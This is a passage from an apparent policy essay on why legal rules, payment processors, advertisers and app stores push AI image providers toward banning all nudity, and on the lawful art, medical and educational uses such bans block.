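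The law takes account of how a developer releases an open-weight model. The developer has to consider foreseeable ways around its safeguards that do not require "significant technical modification". Further training can restore an ability that filtering removed, and how far this requirement covers such training may become an important legal question.

### Britain's several measures

British law addresses the tool, the image and the user separately. The Crime and Policing Act 2026 makes it a crime to make, adapt or supply a nudification tool. It also requires companies to remove nonconsensual intimate images within 48 hours of being told about them and to prevent re-uploads, according to MLex's *Online platforms, AI providers face tighter UK duties* (2026).

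A separate law makes it a crime for a user to create such a picture of an adult or to ask someone else to create one. Parliament passed this law in 2025, but the government brought it into force only after the Grok affair, according to Wiggin's *Non-consensual Intimate Images*. Ministers Hanson and Levitt (2026) wrote that the government also planned to make these priority offences under the Online Safety Act, meaning platforms would have to actively work to prevent them.

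The offenses aimed at users depend on consent, so they give providers little reason to ban all nudity. The offense aimed at tools may give them more reason. The UK government describes it as covering a tool or service that "can generate" apparent intimate images of a person. Its obvious target is apps made to undress people, but a capable general-purpose model can also generate such images. A cautious company may prefer to forbid nudity instead of relying on a court to distinguish its model from those apps.

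### Why it is hard to test for child abuse material

Any service that permits sexual pictures of adults must make sure it does not produce child sexual abuse material. Testing this directly is legally difficult because a test that exposes a failure may itself create illegal material.

The EU allows an exception where national law recognizes a defense for legitimate work, which can include testing whether a system complies with the ban, so the exception's availability can vary between member states. The UK's *Crime and Policing Act 2026* bans making, possessing or supplying a system designed to generate child abuse images, with a maximum sentence of five years. It has defenses for preventing or investigating crime, for the intelligence services, and for people who help the regulator Ofcom with its online safety work. In November 2025, the British government announced plans to let authorized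 developers and child-safety organizations test whether AI models can generate such images.

These limits favor a ban on all sexual content, because a provider can test how well the ban works on lawful pictures of adults. To permit adult sexual content, the provider needs evidence that its system can distinguish adults from children in sexual pictures, and most of the relevant test material is illegal. The provider can test an age estimator on ordinary portraits, but its error rates may differ on sexual images.

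Sexual pictures of adults are easier to test because volunteers can consent, as the Reuters reporters did when they tested Grok. But companies can also limit independent tests. OpenAI's usage policies forbid "unsolicited safety testing", so outsiders who test its safeguards without permission may lose their accounts.

### Card processors, advertising and app stores

A payment company can turn a combination rule into a ban, as happened at Civitai. According to *Civitai Ban of Real People Content Deals Major Blow* (Maiberg, 2025), the site used to permit sexual pictures and pictures of real people but not sexual pictures of real people, and users found ways around the rule. One of its filters looked for celebrities' names together with sexual terms. Another safeguard, described by 404 Media, steered the model away from drawing children whenever a request contained a sexual theme.

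In May 2025, Civitai's card processor stopped serving it. Chief executive Justin Maier told users that the processor did "not wish to support platforms that allow AI-generated explicit content", LA Weekly reported. Civitai could have kept the processor by banning explicit content, but Maier decided to look for another that specialized in high-risk businesses. Civitai then announced that it had to remove content depicting real people to continue talks with such processors. It also cited the Take It Down Act and the EU's AI Act, although at least the American law does not forbid ordinary pictures of real people.

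The first processor objected to explicit content in general, while Civitai's talks with the specialists required a ban on likenesses of real people. The payment companies could check either ban more easily than they could check how well Civitai recognized the forbidden combination. Civitai kept the sexual content and banned the likenesses. It said it was working on standards for verifying consent, which might allow some likenesses to return.

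Tensor.Art, a similar site, went further under pressure from payment processors. It temporarily restricted both pornographic models and models of celebrities, according to 404 Media's *Payment Processors Are Pushing AI Porn Off Its Biggest Platforms*.

Other partners can impose a ban through their terms. Stability AI, which makes Stable Diffusion, has forbidden people to use its models for sexually explicit content since July 31, 2025. Civitai responded by removing Stability AI's core models from its image generator, according to its *Update on Stability AI Acceptable Use Policy Change* (2025).

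Advertising rules can favor a ban even more clearly. In 2024, Google announced that advertisers could no longer promote services that generate synthetic content containing nudity, according to Search Engine Roundtable's *Google Ads To Disallow Services For Deepfake Sexual Content*. The rule applies regardless of consent, so even a service that permits only nude pictures of invented adults cannot advertise on Google.

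Apple's 2026 rule against nudification apps also targets the tool. The makers of a photo editor would have good reason to refuse all nude edits, because losing access to the App Store would probably hurt them far more than losing the users who want such edits.

### What gets lost

A ban on nudity also blocks classical figure studies, anatomical drawings and pictures that show how to examine a breast for lumps. The exceptions Google may allow could cover such uses, but applying them means deciding whether a picture is really educational or artistic. With exceptions, the ban becomes a combination rule again, because it forbids nudity only when there is no legitimate purpose.

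Automated filters can miss these exceptions. In 2020, Instagram's automated system removed a Brazilian user's post about breast cancer symptoms because some of its photographs showed women's nipples. The company's rules allowed nudity for breast cancer awareness, and it restored the post after the Oversight Board took up the case.

If a provider enforces the ban by changing the model, it can also damage the model's ability to draw things other than nudity. The most aggressive erasure method that Komaei Koma and colleagues tested left the model almost unable to draw two harmless objects together. A filter outside the model avoids this damage.

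Published error rates for filters can understate how much legitimate use a ban blocks. When a provider's filters block all sexual material, as Sora 2's did, every sexual picture they block counts as a correct decision. By that measure, the ban's 90,250 extra refusals in the worked example would not count as errors. A better measure would be how many requests in a random sample of refusals were for lawful pictures to use in art, medicine or education. Providers have records of refused requests, but outsiders usually don't.

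Midjourney responds to complaints about lost art by saying that it wants to be welcoming to as many people as possible. It shows users' creations to one another by default, so its ban on nudity also protects people who do not want to see it. This is a good argument for banning nudity in public galleries but a weaker one for banning it in private pictures, to which Midjourney applies the same rules. Midjourney also describes itself in its guidelines as "a small team", and a simple rule is more attractive to a small team.

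Nudity bans can affect women more than men. Adobe's definition of nudity includes a bare female breast with a nipple, but not a man's bare chest. Adobe explains that its definition covers parts that people would ordinarily keep covered in public, which matches what many users expect. Midjourney's guidelines define nudity less precisely, but if its moderators follow the same convention, they will refuse more pictures of women than of men in otherwise identical scenes.

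### Where the refused users go

A ban can also send people with lawful requests to services with weaker safeguards. Suppose one in ten of the 90,250 additional requests the ban refuses in the example comes from a user who moves to an unmoderated tool. If about 2% of those 9,025 users each make one sexual deepfake they would not otherwise have made, the resulting 190 or so deepfakes would cancel the ban's advantage over the joint rule. The percentages are invented, but the ban refuses so many permitted requests that even a small change in those users' behavior could matter.

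Civitai's ban on depicting real people led at least some users to copy its models to Hugging Face. According to 404 Media, they had begun organizing an archive on Discord after the company indicated that its rules would change but before it announced the ban.

Still, the ban made the models harder to find and use, at least for a time. Before the archive appeared on Hugging Face, Maiberg expected the new policy to significantly hamper the making of nonconsensual AI pornography. A provider can also reasonably argue that other companies' weak safeguards are no reason to weaken its own. This argument is stronger when a user wants a fake nude of a classmate than when a user wants a nude picture of an invented adult, because refusing the second request protects nobody directly.

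### Bikini pictures

In December 2025, WIRED reported that Google's and OpenAI's chatbots could edit photographs of clothed women to show them in bikinis. Even a perfectly enforced ban on nudity would not stop these edits, because a woman in a bikini isn't nude. The EU's new rule generally doesn't cover them either, because it applies only to pictures that show intimate parts or sexually explicit activity.

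The case for banning revealing clothes is weaker than the case for banning nudity. People also make swimwear catalogs, holiday pictures and drawings of athletes, and these uses presumably far outnumber nonconsensual edits, so the ban would refuse more permitted pictures for each violation it stopped. It would also prevent less harm each time, because a bikini edit is usually less harmful than a fake nude.

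The provider therefore still needs a combination rule for real people in revealing clothes. Midjourney warns that it will take "especially strict action" against users who try to sexualize real people with its image editor, even though it already forbids all sexualized imagery. OpenAI forbids editing a picture of anyone without explicit consent, so its rule covers a bikini edit whether or not the result is sexual. But if a woman uploads a photograph of herself to see how she would look in a swimsuit, ChatGPT has to either verify that she is the person in the picture or accept her claim that she is.
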